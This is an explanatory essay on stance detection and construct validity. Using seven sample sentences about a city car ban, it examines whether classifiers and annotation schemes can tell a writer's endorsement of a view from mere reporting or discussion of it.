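# Inferring endorsement from text: can stance detection tell support for a view from discussion of it?

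## Stance detection and the question of construct validity

Stance detection is the task of inferring from a text whether its author is for or against something. A system takes a text and a target, meaning a person, policy or claim, and returns a label, usually favor, against or neutral. Early researchers worked on congressional debates and online forums. Interest grew quickly after *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) described more than 4,000 tweets, each labelled by hand for stance toward one of five targets, including atheism, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion.

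Stance depends on the target as well as the text. A tweet insisting that pregnant women have rights counts as favor when the target is the legalisation of abortion, but as against when the target is the pro-life movement. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) write the task as ŷ = f(t, u), where u is the text, t the target and ŷ one of three labels. Favor covers support or approval, and against covers opposition or criticism. Neutral covers text that is unrelated, purely informational or ambiguous, or that shows no discernible stance. The prompt in *B-CARE* (2026) has a similar third label, "none", which covers "discussing the topic without taking a position".

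Stance is also different from sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text. "The policy is harsh but necessary", an example from Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, has a negative tone but supports the policy. The two also differ in aggregate. In *Stance Detection on Social Media*, Aldayel and Magdy (2020) compared them on the 2016 tweets and found that 60% of the tweets on atheism were positive in tone, while 63% opposed atheism.

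Much of the demand for stance labels comes from people who study public opinion. Aldayel and Magdy list studies that used Twitter posts to gauge reactions to Brexit, Catalan independence and Italy's constitutional referendum of December 2016. Content moderators also need to tell support from discussion. Under its *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy, Meta removes posts that glorify terrorist and hate groups but lets users report on them, discuss them neutrally or condemn them. According to the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, an opinion from the outside body that reviews Meta's moderation, Meta treated the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly "martyr") as praise whenever a post applied it to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals. Meta thought the word probably led to more removals than any other, and conceded that these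 included news reports and neutral discussion.

Researchers also use stance labels to evaluate language models. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) had eight models write essays, poems and other texts about 212 political issues, then used one of the eight, Llama-3.1 70B, to rate each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con". For each of 180 issues, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's texts received the same rating. The scale records which sides of an issue a text highlights, but a writer can list the advantages of a policy without supporting it.

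### Seven sentences about a car ban

What the users of these labels usually want to know is whether an author endorses the target, that is, presents support for it as his or her own position. The subject of a text settles very little of this. Take one target, a ban on cars in a city centre, and seven sentences about it:

| | Sentence | What its author does |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | "The council votes on the car ban on Tuesday." | Reports an event |
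| (b) | "The mayor says the car ban will save lives." | Reports someone else's favourable view |
| (c) | "The car ban will save lives." | Asserts a benefit in the author's own voice |
| (d) | "Sign the petition for the car ban." | Urges readers to act for the ban |
| (e) | "The car ban will ruin the shops." | Predicts harm |
| (f) | "'Save lives'? The car ban only moves the traffic." | Repeats a supporter's words to reject them |
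| (g) | "The car ban is badly designed, and we still need it." | Criticises the design and supports the ban |

All seven examples share a topic and contain the phrase "the car ban", and their other vocabulary does not separate support from opposition either. "Save lives" occurs in the mayor's reported claim (b), the plain assertion (c) and the scornful question (f), but only the writer of (c) presents the words as true. "Badly designed" sounds like opposition, yet the writer of (g) wants the ban. The petition sentence (d) contains no evaluative words.

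In social science, a construct is a property that a researcher wants to measure but cannot observe directly, and an operationalisation is the procedure used to measure it indirectly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which can be operationalised as income, although this ranks a wealthy artist with a low income too low. For the car ban, the construct is endorsement, and the operationalisation consists of the question researchers put to annotators, the labels annotators give, the classifier that reproduces those labels, and the final totals. Construct validity is the extent to which the procedure measures the construct and nothing else. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree, and no single test is enough to establish it.

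### Scoring a classifier against human labels

Papers on stance detection mostly report only how well a classifier's labels match those of human annotators. Suppose an annotator labels (c), (d) and (g) favor, (e) and (f) against, and (a) and (b) neutral. The labels for (b) and (g) are debatable, but we can take them as given. Suppose also that a crude keyword classifier labels any text containing "save lives" favor, any text containing "ruin" or "badly" against, and the rest neutral. Modern prompts are subtler but still draw a little on the same idea. The prompt in *MoPrO-SD* (2026) lists "keywords, phrases, emotions, and tone" as signs of stance and includes a warning about sarcasm.

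A confusion matrix cross-tabulates the two sets of labels:

| Annotator's label | Rule returns favor | Rule returns against | Rule returns neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favor | (c) | (g) | (d) |
| Against | (f) | (e) | |
| Neutral | (b) | | (a) |

The three matches are on the diagonal, so accuracy, the share of texts with the right label, is 3/7, or 43%. Even so, the annotator and the rule have the same totals, with three texts labeled favor, two against and two neutral.

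A classifier's precision for a label is the share of texts given that label that deserve it. The rule returns favor for (b), (c) and (f), and only (c) deserves it, so its precision for favor is 1/3. The other two are false endorsements, texts labeled favor that do not endorse the target. Recall is the share of texts deserving a label that receive it. Three texts deserve favor and the rule finds one of them, so recall is also 1/3. Precision and recall usually differ. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) used GPT-5.4 mini to label the stance of training documents toward eight policy issues. Average recall was 88% and average precision 77%, so the model missed about one stance in eight, and nearly one in four of the stances it reported was wrong. On law and order, precision was 69%, so nearly one in three was wrong. Someone who wants to count supporters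 should look at precision for the favor label first.

F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into a single number, 2PR/(P + R), which is low when either one is low. A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18, though their average is 0.5. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The keyword rule scores 0.33 on favor and 0.5 on each of the others, for a macro-F1 of 0.44. Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on VAST, a benchmark of English texts on many different targets. On a scale of 0 to 100, its F1 scores were 73.95 for favor, 78.25 for against and 82.05 for neutral, for a macro-F1 of 78.08. Its labels matched the annotators' on 78.5% of the texts.

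Small choices in how scores are averaged can make a system look much better than it is. For their 2016 competition, Mohammad and colleagues pooled the tweets on all five targets and averaged the F1 scores for only the favor and against labels. The winner, out of 19 teams, scored 67.8. A rule that ignores the tweet and returns each target's most common label scored 65.2, because most tweets on climate change were favorable and most tweets on each of the other four targets were hostile. When they computed the score for each target separately and then averaged, the winner scored 56.0 and the rule scored 40.1.

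The human labels also need checking, because annotators disagree. At least eight people labelled each tweet in the 2016 data, and on average 73.1% of them chose the most popular label. Raw percentages like this are hard to interpret, because people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two annotators. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Suppose both annotators label the same 100 texts, and each labels 90 neutral and 10 favor. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on about 82 texts (81 neutral, 1 favor). If they actually agree on 84, raw agreement is 84%, but kappa is only (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11.

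Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement between annotators, and it works with any number of them and with missing labels. It compares the disagreement within texts to the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled across texts. Suppose three people label the mayor's sentence (b) neutral, neutral and favor, and two of them label the shops sentence (e) against, while the third skips it.

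- Within (b), two of the three possible pairs of labels disagree. Within (e), the only pair agrees. Weighting each sentence by its number of labels gives an observed disagreement of (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 0)/5 = 0.4.
- Among all five labels thrown together, 8 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, so the expected disagreement is 0.8.
- Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

Researchers can also set alpha to treat a clash between favor and against as worse than one between favor and neutral.

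### Why a high score does not settle validity

Jacobs and Wallach describe American hospitals that wanted to enrol the patients with the greatest needs in special care programmes, and used models that predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for needs. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because costs were the wrong thing to predict.

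Stance labels can have the same problem. The questionnaire that Mohammad and colleagues gave their annotators told them they could choose "supports" if the tweet was "echoing somebody else's favorable stance", for instance in a news story or a quotation, even where the tweeter's own stance was impossible to infer. Under that instruction, "favor" is the correct label for the mayor's sentence (b). A classifier that reproduced such labels perfectly would still label people who only report a view as supporters of it. Mohammad and colleagues also excluded every tweet on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed, 28% of the total. That is sensible for building a benchmark, but it removes many of the ambiguous texts on which a user would most like to know how the classifier behaves.

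Consistency is no substitute for validity either. A method is reliable if it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. The keyword rule is perfectly reliable, yet it gives the scornful question (f) the same wrong label every time.

Better evidence has to come from outside the labels. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. For endorsement, one obvious measure to compare against is what writers say when asked directly. Jacobs and Wallach add that the other measure must itself have good evidence behind it, because agreement with a poorly tested measure creates a false sense of security. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) met a similar problem in *Beyond the pale*, when they searched for extremist writing in a sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. They used one model, Gemma 4, to pick out extremist documents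 and another, GPT-4o mini, to recheck the picks. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 texts that both models had passed. Ten were extremist and six more were hate speech. Four were news articles about extremist or terrorist events, and one was a text arguing against extremism. Thirty texts and one reader are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that both models can mistake a report about extremism for extremist writing.

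A measure has discriminant validity when it is distinct from measures of other constructs, and a measure of endorsement most needs to be distinct from measures of topic. The two can still correlate, because measures should correlate as much as their constructs do, and people who write about a car ban often have a view on it. A fair test therefore keeps the topic fixed and varies what writers do with it, as the seven sentences do. A measure of endorsement has to score the mayor's reported claim (b) differently from the author's own claim (c), whereas a topic detector would score them alike.

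Researchers seldom carry out such checks. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried one on a score for gratitude in online comments, which matched human labels very well. Features built from the comments' vocabulary, which they treat as a proxy for topic, explained about 78% of the variation in the score, while length and punctuation explained about 2%. Some of that 78% is unavoidable, since grateful people write "thanks", which any word count will pick up. But the figure suggests that a score can match human labels closely and still be hard to distinguish from vocabulary. They also coded 17 influential papers that propose text-based measures of social concepts. Eleven gave full evidence of reliability, usually as agreement among annotators. One gave full evidence of convergent validity, and none gave full evidence of discriminant validity.

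## What it means for a text to endorse something

Nobody can check whether a classifier measures endorsement without a definition that settles particular sentences. At least five definitions are plausible, and each makes an author an endorser of the car ban on a different condition:

- Private attitude: the author favours the ban, whatever the text contains.
- Expressed position: the text presents support for the ban as the author's own position, whatever the author believes.
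- Reader inference: a reader would conclude from the text that the author supports the ban.
- Explicit support: the author states support for the ban itself, in so many words.
- Advocacy: the author tries to get other people to support the ban or act for it.

Someone who sees only the sentence, and knows nothing about who wrote it, would reach these verdicts:

| Sentence | Private attitude | Expressed position | Reader inference | Explicit support | Advocacy |
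|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "The council votes on the car ban on Tuesday." | Unknown | No | No | No | No |
| (b) "The mayor says the car ban will save lives." | Unknown | No | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| (c) "The car ban will save lives." | Unknown | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear |
| (d) "Sign the petition for the car ban." | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| (e) "The car ban will ruin the shops." | Unknown | No | No | No | No |
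| (f) "'Save lives'? The car ban only moves the traffic." | Unknown | No | No | No | No |
| (g) "The car ban is badly designed, and we still need it." | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The writer's private attitude is unknown in every example, since even "I support the car ban" can be a lie. The other definitions differ mainly on whether the reported claim (b), the asserted benefit (c) and the petition (d) count as endorsement.

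Sentence (c) mentions only a benefit of the ban. Most readers would infer support, because people who volunteer a benefit of a policy usually like the policy. An explicit-support rule would not count (c) as support. There is a case for this rule, because an opponent could write the same sentence and then add that the ban will bankrupt half the high street. Likewise, a supporter could concede the harm to shops in (e). The rule would class both sentences as neutral, along with much ordinary political speech, in which people argue for things without saying that they support them.

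A student who collects signatures for an hourly wage can write (d) without caring about the ban. The text still expresses support and the student is still advocating, so only the student's private attitude is in doubt. The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished the author of an utterance, who chooses the words, from its principal, whose position the words represent. A volunteer who writes (d) is both, but when the petitioner is paid, the principal is the campaign.

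Whether (b) counts as endorsement depends on who publishes it. Newspaper readers will infer nothing about the reporter's views from the sentence, but on the mayor's own campaign page it is meant to persuade.

### Stance in linguistics

Linguists have mostly treated stance as something a speaker expresses in words. Biber and Finegan (1988), in *Adverbial stance types in English*, studied the adverbials that convey it in 410 British texts. A follow-up, *Styles of stance in English* (1989), added adjectives, verbs and modals, and defined stance as "the lexical and grammatical expression of attitudes, feelings, judgments, or commitment" concerning the content of a message. It counted stance markers in 500 spoken and written texts under 12 headings, such as certainty verbs, doubt adverbs, hedges and predictive modals, then grouped texts with similar counts into six styles, including one called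 "Faceless".

These counts are a poor guide to endorsement, which they were not designed to measure. The predictive modal "will" occurs in the mayor's reported claim (b), the author's own claim (c) and the warning about shops (e). It shows how confidently someone makes a prediction, but not whose prediction it is or which side it helps. The petition sentence (d), the most partisan of the seven, contains no marker from any of the 12 categories.

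John Du Bois, also a linguist, put more weight on the relations between speakers. His 2007 definition of stance, quoted in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), begins "a public act by a social actor". In his "stance triangle", a speaker evaluates an object, takes a position by doing so, and aligns with or against other people who have evaluated the same object. *Taking a stance on emotion* (Du Bois and Kärkkäinen, 2012) adds that alignment comes in degrees and that speakers often keep it strategically ambiguous.

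In these terms, the author of the scornful question (f) evaluates the ban and aligns against a supporter of it. In (b), the mayor evaluates the ban, while the author neither evaluates it nor aligns with the mayor.

*Guiding Computational Stance Detection with Expanded Stance Triangle Framework* (Liu, Yap and colleagues, 2023) adapts the triangle to tweets, which often don't mention the target. One tweet reads "I believe in SCIENCE. I wear a mask for YOUR PROTECTION." Its explicit objects are masks and science. Liu and colleagues link each explicit object to the target with a value of 1 if the two stances should match, −1 if they should be opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. Masks and Dr. Fauci, the American health official, get 1, so the tweet's support for masks counts as support for Fauci. Masks and "covid is a hoax" get −1, and masks and "CD Disk" get 0.

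The link to Fauci comes from the politics of the pandemic, not from the tweet itself. A person might wear a mask and still think little of Fauci. Liu and colleagues also treat quoting a text as aligning with it, so they count a tweeter who quotes a Bible verse as against atheism. They suggest treating retweets and likes the same way. Assuming that people agree with what they quote is reasonable for scripture, but many people quote their opponents, as in (f).

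### What a reader would infer

Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, gives the most careful version of the reader-inference definition. Burnham starts from the 1988 definition of stance but omits the words about lexical and grammatical expression, which leaves an individual's attitudes, feelings, judgments or commitment. Stance is then a property of a person, namely how they would answer a proposition such as "Are you voting for Joe Biden?".

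Burnham uses textual entailment to infer a person's stance from a text. A text entails a hypothesis if a human reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true, even if it does not follow logically. Stance detection then means determining whether someone who read the text in a given context would infer that it expresses support for a position. Burnham adapts this definition from Aldayel and Magdy and adds that the text itself must express the stance, which rules out guessing someone's view of abortion from posts about other subjects.

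Context here includes both the information in the text and what the reader already knows, so two readers can apply the definition correctly and disagree. Burnham gives the example of a tweet by Donald Trump, "It's freezing and snowing in New York – we need global warming!", and takes it to entail that Trump supports global warming. A reader who knew how often Trump had mocked warnings about climate change would take it as another joke about those warnings.

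Real annotators run into the same difficulty. Burnham picks out two tweets about Trump from the 2016 stance competition that appear to side with Univision, a Spanish-language broadcaster then feuding with him. One is labelled against Trump and the other neutral, apparently because only some of the labellers knew about the feud. The tweet labelled against Trump begins "So I guess Univision is Fair & Balanced", which could well be sarcasm, in which case the label is backwards.

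Burnham also measured how often two human coders disagreed about whether a text approved of Trump. They disagreed on 19.5% of the texts that contained the word "Trump" and 34.0% of those that did not. Some of the gap may come from the type of text, since the data combined tweets with sentences from congressional newsletters, and every newsletter sentence contained the name. Still, the gap is large enough that anyone who defines endorsement by what readers infer should specify the reader by recording what the annotators knew and what background the classifier had.

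### Four questions behind one label

A label of favor, against or neutral merges the answers to four questions: whether the text addresses the target, whose view it gives, which direction that view takes, and how far the author commits to it.

| Sentence | Target addressed? | Whose view? | Direction | Author's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Council vote | Yes | Nobody's | None | None |
| (b) Mayor's claim | Yes | The mayor's | Favor | None |
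| (c) "Will save lives" | Yes | The author's | Favor, on one effect | Strong on the benefit, unstated on the ban |
| (d) Petition | Yes | The author's, or a campaign's | Favor | Strong in public, through a call to act |
| (e) "Will ruin the shops" | Yes | The author's | Against, on one effect | Strong on the harm, unstated on the ban |
| (f) "'Save lives'?" | Yes | A supporter's, then the author's | Favor, then against | Strong, for the author's view only |
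| (g) "Still need it" | Yes | The author's | Against the design, favor for the ban | Strong on both |

Grammarians make some of the same distinctions. *The grammatical marking of stance* (Biber, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) separates epistemic stance, which concerns certainty, from attitudinal stance, which concerns feelings and judgments, and treats the attribution of stance to a speaker or writer as a further topic. Changing "will" to "might" in (c) weakens the author's commitment without changing the direction of the view or whose view it is.

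Texts that take the same side can also differ in whose view they express. *Stance-taking and participation framework in museum commenting platforms* (2019) combines Goffman's distinctions with the stance triangle to analyze 3,064 texts from a visitor book at the Florida Holocaust Museum. The visitors almost uniformly condemned the Holocaust and sided with the museum, so a three-way label would have put nearly all of them in one class, even though they differed in how they positioned themselves.

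The merging causes the most trouble in the neutral class. Besides unrelated and ambiguous texts, this class usually includes both the council notice (a), where nobody holds a view, and the mayor's claim (b), where somebody does. Aldayel and Magdy cite an argument from sociolinguistics that no stance is completely neutral, because people tend to position themselves through what they write. If so, a neutral label often means that the annotator could not find the writer's position, and it reflects the annotator's information as much as the text.

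If annotators record the answers separately, researchers can apply several definitions of endorsement to the same annotations. To measure expressed position, they would count texts in which the view is the author's and favours the target. To measure explicit support, they would also require a commitment to the target itself, which excludes (c). To measure advocacy, they would need an additional code for calls to action. They cannot determine an author's private attitude from these codes, because that requires evidence from outside the text.

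Separate labels give annotators more work and more places to disagree. But they let a researcher see whether two people who labelled (b) differently disagreed about the mayor's view or the author's, which a kappa on the merged label cannot show.

### Splitting a broad target into statements

Sentences (c) and (g) are awkward partly because "the car ban" covers several targets, including its effects on safety and on shops, its particular design, and the principle behind it. Survey researchers deal with broad targets by asking about several specific statements and combining the answers. The statements should cover all the relevant parts of the target, a property known as content validity.

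Fang, Giachanou and Bagheri (2022), in *Improving Stance Detection by Leveraging Measurement Knowledge from Social Sciences*, tried this on Dutch political tweets about the traditional division of gender roles. They collected tweets from 13 parties and their politicians between 2017 and 2021, and kept 2,601 that contained words such as "woman" or "father". They trained BERTje, a Dutch language model, on 9,345 pairs of sentences to judge whether one sentence entails another. These sentences described concrete scenes, like "Two dogs are fighting", and none were about gender roles.

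In one condition the hypothesis was "I am in favour of traditional gender role division". In the other the researchers used 11 items from an established Dutch survey, among them "Only men should contribute to the family income" and "It is unnatural for women in firms to have control over men". Two researchers then read the tweets that the model had scored highest for entailment:

| Tweets checked | Precision, single statement | Precision, 11 survey items |
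|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 10% | 70% |
| Top 50 | 20% | 52% |
| Top 100 | 22% | 42% |

In a random sample of 100 tweets, 11% favoured the traditional division, so for the top 10 the single statement did no better than chance. The researchers repeated the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 200 labelled tweets, and accuracy rose from 58% to 72.5%. Both models are old, the study covered one target, and it did not measure how many relevant tweets the survey items missed. The gain also did not carry over to parties, since with either kind of hypothesis the model's average scores were almost unrelated to how the parties' own voters had answered the survey.

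The approach suits the car ban well. Suppose the statements are "The ban will make the streets safer", "The ban is well designed" and "The city needs the ban". Then (c) supports the first and doesn't address the others, while (g) contradicts the second and supports the third. Neither has to be classified as for or against the ban as a whole. The difficulty returns when researchers average the answers, because an average gives every statement equal weight. The two answers for (g) average to neutral, although its writer plainly wants the ban. Researchers can avoid this problem by including a statement about overall support and reporting it separately.

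### Messages and persons

Bhattacharya and colleagues raise the more basic objection that stance belongs to people, while most researchers measure it in messages. They think researchers do this because posts are easier to collect than information about the people who write them. They distinguish a stance, which is generally a public statement of an evaluation, from an attitude, which is a private and enduring evaluation. A single message's stance is closer to a public statement, and a user's stance is closer to an attitude. Attitudes also vary in certainty, importance to the holder and moral weight, which one post rarely reveals.

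This matters for studying public opinion. If one enthusiast posts 50 messages for the car ban and 50 residents post one message each against it, half the messages support the ban, but only one of the 51 people does. Several posts by one person also give better evidence of that person's view than any single post. Someone who writes (b), then (c), then (d) is probably not a neutral reporter of the mayor's opinions.

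Some of the evidence that users are easy to classify is impressive. Darwish and colleagues (2020), cited by Bhattacharya and colleagues, grouped Twitter users by the similarity of their tweets, their hashtags and the accounts they retweeted. Among the 500 or 1,000 most active users, the groups were 98% pure, meaning that nearly everyone in a group was on the same side. But the most active users are likely to be the most partisan, so the result is weak evidence about people who post twice a year.

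Bhattacharya and colleagues propose going further, using language models to infer users' values, personalities and moral outlook from their posts, and then to infer stances from these, including stances on targets nobody has yet asked about. Burnham's definition excludes this from stance detection, and it is the better definition for studying endorsement. If a system labels someone a supporter of the car ban because people with similar values tend to support it, the label is based on a correlation in a population, and the person may never have written about the ban. Collecting more posts doesn't correct for deliberate misrepresentation either, since a paid petitioner can write (d) every day for a month.

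### Text written by a language model

A researcher who doubts that a text reflects its human author's view can at least ask the author in confidence. A language model's answer to a survey is more text generated in response to another prompt, so researchers have no independently known private attitude against which to check the first text. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, Liu and Ren (2026) set aside whether models have beliefs and measured how far a model's expressed stance changes with the request.

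They put 104 questions to eight models, each in five phrasings. In one, the prompt asked what mainstream experts generally hold. In another, it asked for the model's personal position "as an agent with your own views and perspectives". Their simplest measure is the attribution rate, which compares the number of first-person phrases in a response, such as "I think" and "in my view", with the number of third-party phrases, such as "research shows" and "experts argue":

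attribution rate = first-person phrases / (first-person phrases + third-party phrases)

A response with two first-person phrases and one third-party phrase scores 2/3, or 0.67. A response with neither has no score, and Liu and Ren drop it.

They call the rate "easy to game" because "inserting 'I think' costs nothing". Sentence (c) has no attribution phrase, so it has no score. "I think the car ban will save lives" scores 1, the maximum, although the added words make the claim, if anything, less certain. If "the mayor says" is on the list of third-party phrases, (b) scores 0. The rate therefore gives some indication of whose view a text presents, but not of whether that view is for or against something, and it fails whenever an author asserts something without an attribution phrase.

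To compute their main measure, stance density, Liu and Ren have two language models label each sentence as fact or reported opinion, as the speaker's own stance, or as filler, and count a label only if both agree. Stance density is the share of non-filler sentences that express the speaker's own stance. When the prompt only asked for the model's "take" on a question, most models had an attribution rate near zero but a stance density between 0.27 and 0.48. They usually took positions without saying "I think", as in (c).

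The two measures can also change by different amounts when the prompt changes. From the expert prompt to the personal one, Gemini-3.1-Pro's attribution rate rose by 0.47 and its stance density by only 0.09, while Gemma-3-27B's density rose by 0.55. Liu and Ren had no human labels to check the two judges against and did not record how often the judges disagreed, so the exact densities may be somewhat off. But the gap between vocabulary and content is large enough that a fair amount of judging error would not eliminate it.

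A single text is weak evidence about a model because the prompt accounts for so much of it. A user who requests a persuasive essay is something like Goffman's principal. Across many prompts, however, researchers can measure which positions a model expresses by default, how easily a request changes them, and whether the model stays on the same side of an issue. Liu and Ren tested the last of these by comparing each model's overall stance under three phrasings that left room for an opinion. Agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.22 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect. Both reversals and shifts from neutral to positive lower this figure, so it does not show that models constantly contradict themselves.

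### Matching the definition to the use

Expressed position is the best default definition for most purposes. It matches the ordinary meaning of "endorsement" for a text, separates the mayor's claim from the author's, and works for both people and language models. Content moderators need it to remove praise while leaving news reports alone. When users praise a banned group in coded language, moderators also need reader inference, using readers who know the code.

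Pollsters want to know people's private attitudes, and should count people instead of posts. An expressed position is useful to them to the extent that it matches the same people's survey answers. Someone compiling a list of named supporters should insist on explicit support, because wrongly adding a person is worse than leaving one out. Researchers who track campaigns or propaganda should code advocacy, counting a paid petitioner the same as a believer.

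## The questions annotators are asked and where they disagree

A definition of endorsement affects the data only if it reaches the annotators. Annotators get a text, a target, a question and a short list of labels, and two research groups that define endorsement the same way can still collect very different labels. Three of the sentences about the car ban show this: the council notice (a), the mayor's claim (b) and the mixed verdict (g), "The car ban is badly designed, and we still need it."

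### Five label schemes

Mohammad and colleagues labelled their tweets for SemEval-2016, part of a yearly series of language-processing competitions. Annotators chose what was "most likely to be true about the tweeter's stance or outlook towards the target" from the tweet alone. Their four options were that the tweeter supports the target, opposes it, is neutral, or has left no clue. The instructions listed five grounds for "supports", including explicit support, support for an ally of the target, and opposition to a rival. The fifth was the rule about echoing somebody else's stance, under which (b) counts as support. Example (g) counts as explicit support, and (a) offers no clue.

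Annotators could choose "neutral" only when a tweet gave positive evidence of neutrality, as in "Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses." They chose it for fewer than 1% of the tweets, so Mohammad and colleagues merged it with "no clue" into one class, "neither in favor nor against". Nearly all the tweets in that class are there because annotators could not tell what the tweeter thought, so an analyst who reports these tweeters as undecided will almost always be wrong.

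In the Fake News Challenge of 2017, 50 teams built systems to compare a news article with a headline. The article could agree with the headline, disagree with it, discuss the same topic without taking a definite position, or be unrelated. Of the labels in widely used schemes, "discuss" comes closest to a label for reported views. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the scheme with a headline about Palestinians fleeing floods as Israel opens dams. The agreeing article gives the flooding and the opened dams as fact. The discussing article begins "Palestinian officials say" and adds that Israel denies the claim. The disagreeing article consists mainly of the Israeli denial, which comes from an official statement and not from the journalist. An article can therefore count as disagreeing because of a view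 it reports, if that view gets most of the space. By the same logic, an annotator could defend "agree" for an article that reported only the mayor's claim (b), although "discuss" fits the definition better.

Here the target is a claim in a headline, which changes how (g) is labeled. It belongs in "discuss" under the headline "Car ban will save lives", because its writer doesn't mention lives, but in "agree" under "City needs car ban".

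The Fake News Challenge also shows how easily a stance competition can end up mainly testing whether systems can match topics. In its training data, 73.1% of the headline-article pairs are unrelated, 17.8% discuss, 7.4% agree and 1.7% disagree. The organisers created the unrelated pairs by matching headlines at random with articles on other topics, so they are easy to spot. A system earned a quarter of a point for deciding correctly whether a pair was related, and another three quarters for the right label within the related pairs. Hanselowski and colleagues calculated that a system which spotted every unrelated pair and labelled everything else "discuss" would score 0.833, higher than the winning entry's 0.820. The same researchers found that the top three systems tended to choose "discuss" whenever the text contained words like "reports", "said" or "allegedly".

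Two other schemes have events as targets. RumourEval, a competition held in 2017 and 2019, labels tweets in conversations about unconfirmed news as "support", "deny", "query" or "comment". "Support" and "deny" concern whether the rumour is true, and "query" is for tweets that ask for evidence. *Will-They-Won't-They* (Conforti, Berndt and colleagues, 2020) uses a related scheme for WT–WT, a set of 51,284 tweets about five proposed company mergers. "Support" means that the tweet states the merger will happen, and "refute" means that it expresses doubt that it will. "Comment" is for tweets about the merger that do neither, and "unrelated" is for tweets that are not about the merger.

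One tweet in WT–WT warns that cancer patients will suffer if the pharmacy chain CVS buys the insurer Aetna. It is labeled "comment" because the writer gives no opinion on whether the purchase will go through. A shared headline, "Cigna to acquire Express Scripts for $52B", is labeled "support". These labels suit economists who want to know what the market expects. But someone who combined WT–WT with SemEval data because both have a label for support would be mixing predictions that a merger will happen with expressions of approval.

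The prompt in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* separates topic from stance. The model first decides whether a document "discusses, refers to, or clearly implies" a policy issue, and a merely related topic does not count. It then decides whether the document expresses a position and which way the "overall thrust" goes. Support and oppose are only for positions that are explicit or strongly implied, and genuinely balanced documents are neutral. Because the output contains both answers, a recipe and an even-handed account of a policing bill no longer share a label. Under the overall-thrust rule, (g) is support. The mayor's claim (b) is still a problem, because the instruction concerns a position that "the text expresses", and (b) expresses the mayor's.

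On a literal reading of each scheme's definitions, the three sentences come out as follows:

| Scheme | Target | (a) Council vote | (b) Mayor's claim | (g) "Still need it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | The car ban | Neither | Favor | Favor |
| Fake News Challenge | Headline: "Car ban will save lives" | Discuss | Discuss, arguably agree | Discuss |
| RumourEval | Rumour: the council will ban cars | Comment | Comment | Comment |
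| WT–WT | Event: the council will ban cars | Comment | Comment | Comment |
| Discussed, then stance | The car ban | Discussed, neutral | Discussed, neutral or support | Discussed, support |

Even an annotator who understood all three sentences perfectly would produce these rows. The writer of (g) wants the ban but is labeled a supporter in only two rows. None of the five schemes lets annotators record whose view a text gives, so they always have to group (b) either with the supporters or with texts that contain no view of the ban.

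### The border of the neutral class

Annotators using the same scheme also disagree with each other, mostly about whether a text contains enough evidence of a stance. For the dataset *Mawqif-XT* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, August 2026), three annotators labeled each of 996 Arabic tweets about women driving, electric cars or a three-term school year. They chose between "favor", "against" and "none", which covered both irrelevant tweets and relevant ones without evidence of a stance. Overall agreement was 0.564 by Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two annotators. Agreement was 0.711 for the school year and 0.479 for each of the other two targets.

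All three annotators chose the same label for 627 tweets, and each chose a different label for 44. In 66% of the 369 tweets without full agreement, the disagreement was between "none" and either "favor" or "against", even though "none" was the final label of only 126 tweets (13%). The annotators seldom mistook a supporter for an opponent. They mostly disagreed about whether the author had revealed a position, which is the same judgment that separates endorsement from discussion.

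The figure of 0.564 may well be higher than annotators would have reached on unfiltered tweets. Albalawi and colleagues wanted to study public opinion, so they removed tweets from news and media accounts before annotation, and for the topic of women driving they also filtered out news headlines. News and media accounts are the most likely to post sentences such as (a) and (b).

Support and comment are also hard to tell apart in WT–WT. Ten finance specialists labelled the tweets, with an average kappa of 0.67 between pairs. They disagreed most often over whether a tweet was support or comment, and the systems that Conforti and colleagues tested often confused the same two labels. By comparison, Conforti and colleagues report raw agreement of only 63.7% for the crowd workers who labelled the 2017 RumourEval data.

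Some of the variation in agreement comes from the target. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, two annotators labelled 200 documents on eight policy issues. Their kappa was 0.89 for expanded environmental protection but 0.48 for restrictive financial policy, which the prompt describes as "budget cuts, fiscal conservatism, debt reduction, spending restraint". People who want climate action usually want limits on emissions too, but someone can much more easily want lower debt and oppose budget cuts. Two annotators reading a document with that view may prioritize different parts of the target.

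### What annotators know about the author

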